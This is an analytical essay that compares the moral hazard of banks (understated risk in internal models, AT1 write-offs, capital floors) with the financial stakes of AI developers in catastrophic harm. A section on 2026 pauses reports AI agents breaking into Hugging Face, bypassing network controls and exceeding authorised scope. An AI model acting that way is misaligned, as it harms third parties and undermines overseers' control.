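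Some evidence also suggests that the moral hazard is weaker than the theory predicts. Axios' *Deposit insurance isn't the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) reports on a paper by the sociologists Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, whose data suggest that banks with a bigger government backstop take less dangerous risk. They ask what makes bank executives take excessive risks, which is a fair challenge to a theory that assumes a bank simply does what benefits its shareholders. But this association could also arise if governments that protect banks more generously supervise them more closely, in which case it would support capital rules as much as it undermines the critics.

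The defenders' reply is weaker for internal models than for capital rules in general. The property loans need more than 20 of capital and the safe assets need none, so the regulator has to know which the bank holds. Under the internal ratings-based approach, much of that information comes from the bank, and a low risk estimate both reduces the capital the bank must hold and preserves the value of the guarantee. The capital requirement meant to limit moral hazard therefore relies on an estimate that moral hazard gives the bank a reason to understate, and supervisors have to find and correct any understatement.

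### Debt that absorbs losses

After the crisis, regulators tried to make some of a bank's lenders bear losses again if it failed. Banks now issue bonds that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares when a bank is in serious trouble. If investors believe this will happen, they should charge a risky bank more interest.

Suppose the bank in the example replaces 20 of its deposits with such bonds. If the gamble fails, the assets of 76 cover the remaining deposits of 72 and leave 4 for the bondholders. Bondholders who expect this will ask for 36 in return for their 20. The shareholders then make 6 on average from the gamble, compared with 8 from the safe assets, and the insurer pays nothing. The shareholders have the same incentive as they would without insurance, provided that the bondholders understand the bank's assets and do not expect anyone to rescue them.

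The riskiest of these bonds are Additional Tier 1 (AT1) instruments. Regulators count them as part of a bank's capital, although their holders are lenders, not owners. They had a major test in March 2023, when depositors were withdrawing their money from Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank. On 19 March the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would take it over, and the financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, with a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion.

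The bonds absorbed a large loss that might otherwise have reached the public. A commentary from a Swiss banking-law centre, cdbf.ch's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law*, argues that UBS's board needed a cushion of about CHF 25 billion to accept the deal, of which the write-off supplied about 16 billion and a government guarantee against losses supplied 9 billion. Without the write-off, the commentary says, the merger would have failed or the state would have had to guarantee more. The government still promised other support, including a liquidity backstop of up to CHF 100 billion, which UBS later ended, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*.

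Losses also fell in an unexpected order, because Credit Suisse's shareholders received something for their shares in the takeover while the AT1 holders received nothing. Investors had seen the danger to some extent, since the bonds were trading at around 30% of face value before that weekend. But the price fell that far only once the bank was in crisis, so it is weak evidence that bondholders had restrained Credit Suisse earlier, when restraint would have helped.

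About 3,000 people and firms appealed against the write-off. On 1 October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order in a lead case (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The bonds' terms allowed a write-off only after a defined event, which the court held had not happened because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements. In its view, the state's help gave the bank cash to meet withdrawals but did not add to its capital. The court also found no basis for the write-off in ordinary law, and held that the emergency provision FINMA had relied on was unconstitutional. It did not decide whether the bondholders should get their money back.

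The commentary at cdbf.ch argues that the court separated cash from capital too sharply. Depositors left because they feared further losses, and nobody would provide the capital that might have reassured them. On either view, the bank met its capital requirements but could not survive the weekend without help. Its official ratios were a poor guide to how close it was to failure, though this does not prove that its models understated its risks, since a run can destroy a sound bank.

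FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended the effect of the ruling, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. The bonds therefore remain worthless until the court decides. It has since sided with the authorities in related cases. It upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue, according to Feller and Frey's *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (2026). In October 2026 it published a decision upholding the cancellation of some bankers' bonuses, on the ground that public money should not support them. The AT1 case was still pending on 22 October 2026, as Bilanz reported in *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). American courts have rejected a bondholder claim for about $370 million because Switzerland has sovereign immunity, according to bluewin's *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1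 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*.

The uncertainty gives investors less reason to charge for risk if they think a court may restore their money. FINMA also does not expect loss-absorbing debt to be enough on its own. It approved UBS's latest stabilisation plan in November 2026, and AWP reports that special bonds would bear the losses if the bank failed, but a successful rescue would still need extensive public lending.

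### Where the first loss lands

Even a bank with generous guarantees bears its own loan losses first, without anyone having to sue it. The public covers the losses that remain after the shareholders, and now some bondholders, have lost their money.

Losses caused by an AI developer would follow a different path from a bank's. If someone used its model to attack a water system, the loss would fall first on the people who lost their water, and the developer's own assets might be untouched. Its owners would lose money only if customers left or a court ordered the company to pay, and a government could still rescue the company. Banks also cause some harm to outsiders, as when people lose their jobs in a banking crisis at firms that never borrowed from the failed bank. Bank capital does not compensate those people, and nearly all of an AI developer's victims would be outsiders like them.

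## Did banks understate risk when capital was costly?

The argument from ownership implies that a bank's risk estimates should be roughly right, because its shareholders take the first losses from mistakes. The critics' argument implies that the estimates will be too low, especially where a low figure saves a lot of capital and nobody is likely to notice. Economists have tested both predictions using the records banks send to their supervisors.

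### German loans during the switch to internal models

Germany let banks use internal models for loans from 2007, but supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, which could take five years. In the meantime, the capital required for some of a bank's business loans depended on its own estimates, while the rest still carried the regulators' fixed risk weight. The bank estimated a probability of default for both groups because it had to use a model for three years before seeking approval. A lower estimate reduced required capital only for loans already under an approved model.

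*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022) compares the two groups. It uses data for 2008 to 2012 from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample applied to use internal models, but they accounted for about half of the loans.

| Loans made by the 45 banks, average for 2008–2012 | On internal models | Still on fixed weights |
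|---|---|---|
| Probability of default that the bank reported | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Borrowers that defaulted within a year | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Risk weight (for the fixed-weight loans, the weight that the banks' estimates would have produced) | 49.0% | 59.0% |
| Loss written off when loans went bad | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Borrowers defaulted about one and a half times as often as banks had estimated when the estimate affected capital requirements, and slightly less often than estimated when it did not. The group with more defaults had the lower risk weight.

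In their 2016 working paper, Behn and colleagues put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The averages in the later version imply a shortfall of 0.83 percentage points, ranging from about 1.5 in 2008 to 0.3 in 2010. The 2016 paper also reported higher losses on the loans under internal models. In the later version, the first write-offs are nearly the same in both groups. After the banks' later corrections, final loss rates are 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher on the internal-model portfolios.

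The banks' risk estimates were least accurate for the loans they rated safest. The paper sorts the loans assessed with internal models into four equal groups by reported probability of default, then puts the actual default rates into the regulators' formula to calculate how much capital would have been required.

| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per 100 of unsecured lending, using the reported figure | Using the actual default rate |
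|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | about 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

In the safest group, the banks expected 6 borrowers in 10,000 to default within a year, and 53 did. On Moody's credit rating scale, those rates correspond to a strong Aa3 and a Ba1, which is just below investment grade. Across all four groups, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these loans. The safest group accounts for €24.4 billion of that. The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it treats the default rates of five particular years as long-run averages.

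### Innocent explanations for the German gap

Those five years began with a recession. A probability of default is a long-run average, so defaults should exceed it in a bad year. In 2008 the banks had estimated a probability of default of 1.53% for the loans on internal models, and 3.05% defaulted. If all the borrowers had been alike, the regulators' formula implies that defaults would reach at least 3.05% in about one year in seven even if the 1.53% estimate were accurate. The 2008 result alone is therefore weak evidence that the banks understated risk.

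But the same banks' other loans went through the same recession, and for those the banks had estimated 2.65%, close to the actual figure of 2.57%. The gap between the two groups was 1.6 percentage points in 2008 and still 1.0 in 2012, three years into Germany's economic recovery.

The two groups also contain different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues look at companies that borrowed in the same year from two of the 45 banks, one of which had already moved its loan to an internal model while the other had not. Both banks estimated the same company's probability of default, but the estimate that counted towards capital was 22% to 29% lower. The result holds after controlling for differences between the banks in each year. This comparison alone cannot show which bank was right, but the default rates in the first table suggest that it was the bank with nothing to gain from a low estimate.

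Banks might instead have moved their most flattering models first. The approval process worked against this, because supervisors held back models with short records or poor results. The approved models were slightly better at telling borrowers who would default from those who would not. But a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate the risk of all of them, and the capital requirement depends on the level of estimated risk.

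Chance is not a plausible explanation either, given about 238,000 yearly observations of loans on internal models. The errors also follow the banks' incentives. A bank with little capital to spare reported a lower probability of default than a better-capitalised bank did for the same company in the same year. Among banks with capital ratios above 16.7%, the understatement disappeared and even reversed. Banks that earned most of their income from lending reported lower figures than banks with large investment-banking businesses. The result for size fits this pattern less neatly, since larger banks tended to report higher estimates than smaller ones, but the paper made no firm prediction about size.

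The understatement came mainly from new loans. By 2010, banks had understated defaults by about 1 percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to internal models. Supervisors would easily have spotted such a change. The paper suggests that banks may have stopped entering unfavourable judgments into the models, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's management.

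Risk estimates on new loans could also be too low even if every bank reported what it believed. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model can offer the best terms and win the business, so the register would contain too many underestimates. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Behn and colleagues cannot exclude it.

Interest rates are the best evidence that banks knew the loans were riskier than they reported. Banks charged more on loans under internal models, even to the same company in the same year, whereas a bank that won a loan because it was too optimistic about the borrower should have charged less. But this is also the thinnest part of the data. The register does not record interest rates, so they were worked out from repayment schedules and company accounts, which was possible for only about 11,800 observations. A bank may also charge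 a borrower more for reasons other than default risk.

A separate check produced similar evidence. In 2013 the European Central Bank (ECB) examined the books of 25 German banks and had them add about €3 billion to their provisions for business loans. Behn and colleagues find that the additions tended to be larger at banks with more of their lending under internal models, though the correlation is moderate (0.33).

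Supervisors missed all this because they had hundreds of models to check and looked at them one at a time, which left too few defaults in each to prove an error. They also did not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues say their results are consistent with supervisors being either overwhelmed or captured by the banks, and that they have no evidence of outright fraud.

### Different banks, one loan

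A syndicated loan is a loan that several banks share. American regulators collect each large bank's estimates for the same loan in the same quarter, which allows an even closer comparison. Plosser and Santos used these records for 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013 in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), a New York Fed staff report. Fifteen banks, with average assets of almost $2 trillion, reported probabilities of default. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reaches the same conclusions.

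The study measured how far each bank's estimate for a loan was from the median estimate among the banks reporting on it. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less Tier 1 capital relative to their risk-weighted assets tended to report lower estimates. In the 2014 version, a capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimated probability of default 0.07 percentage points lower. Over whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about 1 percentage point. For an average loan in the sample, lowering the estimated probability of default from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the risk weight from about 90% to 75%, which reduces the required capital by a sixth.

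Since the banks were all judging the same loan, the mix of assets cannot explain the differences in their risk estimates. Reverse causation cannot explain them either, because low estimates raise a bank's reported capital ratio, which would produce the opposite pattern. Two other objections are more serious.

A bank that is relaxed about risk might hold little capital and also sincerely see little danger in its borrowers. Plosser and Santos therefore compare each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in attitude, and the link between low capital and low risk estimates remains. A bank might also join only those syndicates where it thinks better of the borrower than the other lenders do. They test this on the banks that arranged the loans, which have less freedom to choose because they must also consider fees and a client relationship. Among these banks, the link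 was even stronger in the first quarter after a loan was made.

They also compare the estimates with the interest rates on the loans. At banks with little capital, the reported probability of default explained less of the interest rate the bank had set. If these banks had simply been optimistic about risk, they would have charged lower rates too. The link between low capital and low estimates was stronger for loans to private companies, which usually have no public credit rating to check the bank's estimate against.

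This study compares banks' risk estimates with each other, not with actual defaults, so it cannot show whether the low-capital banks were too optimistic or the others too pessimistic. Some of the fifteen banks were still in a trial period in which their models did not yet set their capital requirements, so they gained little immediately from a low estimate. The study argues that such banks still have reason to choose methods that will give them favourable results later.

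The German and American results also disagree about which loans are most affected. Behn and colleagues find the most understatement on the safest loans, and explain it by the shape of the capital formula, in which a small cut to a low risk estimate saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos find that the link to capital is strongest on the riskiest loans, and explain it by the same shape, since a bank has to cut a high estimate further to save as much. Because the same formula is used to explain opposite patterns, neither result gives the explanation much support. Part of the disagreement may come from the units. Plosser and Santos measure gaps in percentage points, so if banks short of capital cut every estimate by a fifth, the gaps would look largest on the riskiest loans.

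### Trading desks

Trading models produce a forecast every day, so errors show up faster. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, counted the days on which a bank's trading loss exceeded its own value-at-risk estimate. Banks had substantially more of these exceptions in the quarter after their equity capital fell. The paper's first draft (2014) reported three times as many exceptions after equity fell by one standard deviation. The effect was strongest at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain. Sizova, in a paper on the ECB's website, also reports that banks understated risk, using a larger hand-collected data set.

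Bad luck is a more serious rival explanation here than it is for loans. A market shock can both reduce a bank's equity and push its losses past what a model fitted to calmer prices predicts. Looking at exceptions one quarter after equity falls reduces this problem but does not remove it, because turbulence often lasts for months. The concentration of exceptions in strained periods therefore fits both bad luck and deliberate understatement. To help separate the two, Begley and colleagues also use a jump in the expected benefit of understating risk that the Basel rules create. The rise in the multiplier at the fifth exception is one such jump. There is no reason to expect market turbulence to change at the same point, so if understatement does, incentives are the more likely cause.

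In JPMorgan's case, investigators could read the emails. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested its spare deposits and had built up a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default. At the end of 2011, senior managers wanted the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. In January 2012 the office's value-at-risk rose enough to push the whole bank over its internal limit of $125 million. On 30 January the bank switched the office to a new model. For the same positions on one day in late January, the old model gave a value-at-risk of $132 million and the new one gave $66 million.

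JPMorgan's management task force reported in January 2013 that the new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied figures by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The task force also found that the office had pressed for quick approval, and it found some evidence that this had hurried the reviewers. In May 2012 the bank abandoned the model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The positions eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

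The arithmetic error was unintentional, and some staff sincerely believed that the old model overstated the risk. But the people who held the positions had sponsored the new model, it produced the lower figure they needed, and nobody checked it as hard as they would have checked a model that doubled the figure. A bank can understate its risk in this way without anyone deciding to deceive a supervisor.

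JPMorgan's shareholders bore the whole loss, though the bank still made a record profit that year. The shareholders' exposure to billions in losses did not make the bank's risk estimate accurate, because the staff who chose the model were trying to stay within a risk limit and stood to lose only a bonus or a job. Deposit insurance may have made the position cheaper to fund, but the immediate reason for the new model was internal.

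### Before and after approval

The widest study, *The manipulation of basel risk-weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014), covers 115 banks in 21 developed countries, all of which eventually won approval to use internal models for loans. It tracks each bank's ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets, which fell after approval.

Regulators intended some fall in risk weights. They set the formula so that internal models would give slightly lower capital requirements on average, to compensate banks for the cost of building them. In the German sample, the formula would have lowered the average weight on the loans still awaiting approval from 61.6% to 59.0%. Banks may also have moved into safer assets, or learned that their loans were safer than the fixed weights implied. Mariathasan and Merrouche control for the types of asset a bank holds, and report that neither modelling choices nor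 better measurement can account for the whole fall. The fall was largest at weakly capitalised banks.

Mariathasan and Merrouche's method is the least able to rule out innocent causes, because it uses data on whole banks rather than individual loans. Two banks with the same share of business lending can have very different customers. *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*, a column summarising their work, offers a more direct test. It separates the banks that authorities had to resolve between 2007 and 2010 from those that survived. Before approval, the ratio helped to tell the two groups apart. Afterwards this was much harder, although a better measure of risk should have made it easier.

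### Identical portfolios

Supervisors' own comparisons are more favorable to the banks. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to rate the same borrowers. The banks mostly agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk but disagreed on how risky they were. Assuming each bank had a capital ratio of 10%, the committee estimated that replacing a bank's own estimates with the typical bank's would move its ratio by up to 2 percentage points in either direction, but by less than 1 point at 22 of the 32 banks. Across a wider group of more than 100 banks, the committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights to real differences in what the banks held. The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking rule-maker, reported in the same year that about half of the variation among European banks came from their mix of assets and the share of those assets they assessed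 with internal models.

A bank can also have good reason to disagree with its peers. In a Federal Reserve Board study, Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that, for the same loans, the bank with the highest estimates of loss given default would need twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest. They note that banks differ in how they manage and recover bad debts, so the true loss on a loan can depend on which bank made it. Plosser and Santos found that a bank's capital was linked to its probabilities of default but not to its estimates of loss given default, so the input on which banks disagree most shows the least sign of deliberate understatement.

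In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues attribute differences in how banks assess the same borrower's risk to the banks' models, incentives and private information. Loans that lenders disagreed about more had higher interest rates from the start, so some of the disagreement probably reflected real uncertainty about the borrower.

These comparisons weaken the claim that low risk weights are mostly manipulation, but they do little to answer the more specific finding that estimates are lowest at banks short of capital. Honest differences of opinion would have no reason to follow that pattern. Comparing banks also cannot reveal an error they all share. If every bank estimates 0.06% for a group of borrowers and the true figure is 0.5%, the comparison will show perfect agreement.

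### Guarantees, optimism and the owners' stake

Bank owners take the first losses, but this did not keep risk estimates accurate where a low estimate saved a lot of capital and was hard to detect. Where German banks had capital to spare, their estimates were adequate or even too cautious, so the owners' stake may have some effect. The interest rates German banks charged suggest that they knew the risk and priced it without reporting it.

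It is harder to say how much of this is due to deposit insurance and expected rescues. Regulators usually require more capital than shareholders would choose, so even a bank without a guarantee would gain by understating its risk. When a bank has little capital, a guarantee is worth more to it and an honest estimate costs it more, so the two motives rise and fall together in the data. To separate them, a researcher would need to compare banks with similar capital but different prospects of rescue, and none of these studies does so.

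Optimism is also hard to rule out. Plosser and Santos control for optimism that lasts, but a bank's confidence can change from year to year, and a confident bank may let its capital run down while lowering its risk estimates. The pricing evidence is the main reason to doubt that optimism explains everything.

### What regulators changed

The ECB, which took over the supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, began a review of their internal models in 2017. About 100 staff carried out more than 200 on-site examinations. When the review ended in 2021, the ECB let the banks keep their models if they fixed the faults it had found. It reported that its decisions had raised the risk-weighted assets under those models by about 12%, or €275 billion. That is far below the 76% in the German calculation, but the two figures cover different loans and years, and the ECB's figure includes safety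 margins for poor data as well as corrections to low estimates. The ECB's increase still means that supervisors who examined approved models closely usually concluded that the models should produce higher numbers.

The Basel Committee's final revisions to Basel III, its post-crisis rules, restrict the models. Banks may no longer estimate the loss given default for companies with annual sales above €500 million. The lowest probability of default that a bank can use for a company rises from 0.03% to 0.05%. This higher minimum would have done little in Germany, where the average estimate in the safest group was already 0.06%, though about 0.5% of those borrowers defaulted.

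The output floor is a broader limit, which caps the reward for a low estimate but doesn't reduce any reward below the cap. Suppose the standard method gives a bank risk-weighted assets of 68 and its own models give 50, as in the re-estimated example at the start. The floor is 72.5% of 68, or 49.3, so the bank keeps its whole saving, though it would gain nothing more by going below 49.3. In the German data, the average risk weight under internal models was about 80% of the average under fixed weights. If the fixed weights would have been similar for both groups of loans, a 72.5% floor would not have applied on average, despite the understated defaults. It would have applied to a bank that held mostly loans in the safest grade, where capital was 1.9 per 100 compared with the standard 8.

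The floor also requires a bank whose loans really are very safe to hold more capital than its risk justifies, which gives it a reason to prefer riskier loans. Regulators dropped flat charges because they created the same incentive.

In the European Union, the floor took effect in January 2025 at 50%. It is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, when EU banks calculate the floor, they may use a weight of 65% instead of 100% for a company with no external rating if they estimate its probability of default at 0.5% or less. Only about 0.1% of the companies in the German study had an external rating, and the median estimated probability of default was 0.38%. Most such loans would therefore qualify for the lower weight, based on the same bank estimates that the floor is meant to check.

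The UK postponed its version three times. Its rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with a floor of 60% that rises to 72.5% in 2030.

The United States has had a stricter limit for years. Its largest banks calculate their requirement under both the standard method and their own models and must meet whichever is higher, so a low estimate from their models doesn't reduce their requirement when the standard method gives the larger figure. In 2023, American regulators proposed to stop using banks' own models for credit risk, but the industry strongly opposed this. They issued a new package of proposals on 19 March 2026, according to a note by lawyers at Simpson Thacher on Columbia Law School's blog. Maya writes in the opinion piece *Easing capital rules will require banks to rediscover self-discipline* that the revised plan lowers capital requirements for the largest banks as well as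 for smaller ones.

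## What an AI developer could lose, and what a catastrophe would cost

Bank shareholders had a clear stake in accurate risk estimates, but that was not always enough to ensure them. The stake of an AI developer's owners is harder to measure. Outsiders could do little more than guess at it for a stand-alone developer until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). American law requires this document from companies that want to sell shares to the public.

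### What Anthropic has and what it owes

At the end of June, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the filing. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding in 2021, so it still had most of its investors' money.

Anthropic raised more in November, when it priced its IPO shares at $83, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The company receives about $79.4 billion, and the co-founders keep the proceeds of the shares they sold themselves (Head Topics, *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*). The share price rose by more than 30% on the first day of trading, to $111.50, which made the company worth about $2 trillion (Anews, 2026, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*).

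The June reserves and the offering total about $211 billion before fees. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes a separate sale of $26 billion in shares to business partners such as Google and Nvidia, which would bring the total to about $237 billion. A round $200 billion is a fair estimate of what Anthropic could pay.

Anthropic's reported losses hardly affect that figure. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. The notes rose in value along with the company, and accounting rules count that rise as a loss although no cash left the company. The operating loss, which excludes the charge, was $693 million in the first half of the year (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing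 opens the books*, 2026) and $567 million in the third quarter (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026).

Anthropic's commitments matter much more. Observer reports that the company has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. About half of the total falls due by 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that the company expects to pay under deals without a fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). So the $200 billion is a snapshot, and Anthropic has promised to spend most of it.

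Suppliers would also compete with victims for whatever was left in a bankruptcy. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, adds up seven contracts worth $630 billion and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion (70%) of that. Suppose Anthropic had $211 billion, did $200 billion of harm and then failed. If suppliers claimed the whole $441 billion and shared the assets with victims in proportion to their claims, the victims would get only about $66 billion. In practice they would get more, because suppliers could rent the capacity to someone else and claim less. With $16 trillion of harm, the suppliers would hardly matter, because the victims' claims would be so much larger.

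### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is private and does not publish full accounts, so outsiders cannot work out its payable assets in the same way. Press reports suggest that it has less room to absorb a loss than Anthropic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a forecast by The Information, a technology publication, that OpenAI will use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. In November OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion (Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026)).

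In June OpenAI had no debt and was spending only $46 million a quarter on buildings and equipment, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). That suggests it owned few data centres that a court could seize and sell.

Google and Meta are in a stronger position because their AI work sits inside very profitable companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and Meta made about $62 billion. Either could pay for a $50 billion accident and survive, and neither depends on the success of its next model. But limited liability can protect a parent company from a subsidiary's debts, so victims might not be able to claim against all of the group's assets. Even if they could, Alphabet's 2024 profit would cover about 0.6% of a $16 trillion loss.

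### Setting the money against a pandemic

The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers published that $16 trillion estimate of COVID-19's cost to the United States in October 2020. About half is lost output, and the rest is the value they placed on deaths, lasting illness and damage to mental health. They assumed that the pandemic would be largely under control by autumn 2021, and more Americans died than they expected. The estimate also leaves out every other country. It is a useful comparison here because several developers treat a model's ability to help with biological weapons as a reason to hold it back.

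Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a disaster on this scale by 0.1 percentage points, say from 0.3% to 0.2%. Its value depends on how much of the loss the decision-maker takes into account.

| Whose loss counts | Size of the loss | Value of the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone harmed | $16 trillion | $16 billion |
| Owners, if their shares become worthless | $2 trillion | $2 billion |
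| The company, counting only what it could pay | $200 billion | $0.2 billion |

A company that counted only damages would refuse a precaution costing $1 billion. Owners who also counted losses on their shares would accept it, but they would refuse one costing $5 billion, even though it would save society more than three times that amount. However much a precaution reduces the risk, owners count at most an eighth of the harm, and a company that counts only the damages it could pay counts an eightieth.

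The $2 trillion is not money that Anthropic holds and could pay out. A share price is what investors will pay now for profits they expect later. The shares belong to the shareholders, and limited liability protects them from the company's debts. Anthropic could turn part of that value into cash in November by selling new shares, because buyers expected it to prosper. After a disaster that people blamed on its model, few would buy. It would be left with its cash, equipment and software, and a model that had just helped someone cause a pandemic would be hard to sell.

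Owners would still lose that value, which gives them a reason to be careful even though no victim could collect it. The table assumes they would lose all of it. If nobody could show which company's model the attackers had used, the shares might recover, and the owners would have less to gain from the precaution.

### The case that these stakes are enough

If a disaster ruined Anthropic and did less than $2 trillion of damage, the company's owners would lose more than the victims. If the disaster were a cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage, for example, shareholders would lose twenty times as much as the victims. So in a wide range of accidents, a leading AI developer could lose more than the harm it caused, whereas the chemical company in the earlier example could lose far less.

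A developer can also lose money through damage to its reputation, without a court case and long before a catastrophe. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut their spending whenever they like. A company that frightened a few banks or governments would notice the lost revenue within weeks.

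But Anthropic cannot protect its reputation just by being careful. It warns in the filing that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careful company therefore shares the benefits of its caution with its rivals and bears part of the loss from their carelessness.

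Anthropic's founders have a lot of their own money at stake. Each of the seven holds between 230 million and 246 million shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026). At the first-day price of $111.50, each founder's stake is worth between $26 billion and $27 billion, far more than the staff who chose JPMorgan's trading model stood to lose. Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, so a disaster would cost them almost everything they own without making any of them poor.

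That link between control and ownership may weaken, because a founder could eventually help run the company with a small fraction of today's stake. The founders together have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and Mint reports that each can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing before losing a say in how the founders vote. They have made non-binding pledges to give away 80%.

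The founders also have a reason beyond money to avoid a catastrophe, since they would have to live through a pandemic like everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, as it explains in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. These arrangements let directors spend more on safety than would maximize profit, but don't require them to spend any particular amount. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the duty to balance these interests.

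### The pauses of 2026

Some of the best evidence that existing stakes influence developers comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 it discovered that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). After another agent got around its network controls on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and restricted much of its other work with them (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

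Later that month the company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, and Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

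When OpenAI first stopped training, no court had ordered it to pay for the Hugging Face attack, so the formula for payable assets cannot explain that decision. Concern for its reputation, pressure from officials and its staff's worries are better explanations. The shelved release is the most impressive of these decisions, because OpenAI acted on an unfavourable result from its own tests before the model reached the public. A bank that raised its own risk estimates and gave up a profitable line of lending would be doing something similar.

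Still, these decisions do not show what a developer would do if caution were very expensive. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% in the quarter of the August pause. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, and the next failure came less than three weeks after that. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for routine office tasks. The pauses did not stop the company from growing, though they probably had costs that will show up later, as newer models arrive late.

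Most of the pauses also followed an incident, and by September a US senator and the Federal Trade Commission were investigating. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have shelved the model without that attention. Outsiders also hear mainly about cases where a company stopped. If a developer saw a similar warning and went ahead, the public would find out only if something went wrong or somebody told them.

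### What it costs to wait

Owners who fear losing $2 trillion in a disaster can also lose much of it by falling behind competitors. Financial Express reports that Anthropic tells investors its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models. Thezvi interprets the filing to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can do more of the work of building their successors.

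If the precaution in the table involves delaying a release, a small effect on the company's competitive position could outweigh the benefit to its owners. Cutting the chance of ruin by 0.1 percentage points is worth $2 billion to them. If the delay also raised the chance of losing half the company's value to a competitor by 0.2 percentage points, it would cost them $2 billion, and they would gain nothing from it. Society would still gain nearly all of the $16 billion, because a customer who moves to a rival is not much of a loss to anyone else. (The exception is if the rival's model is more dangerous, in which case the delay may do less good than it seems.)

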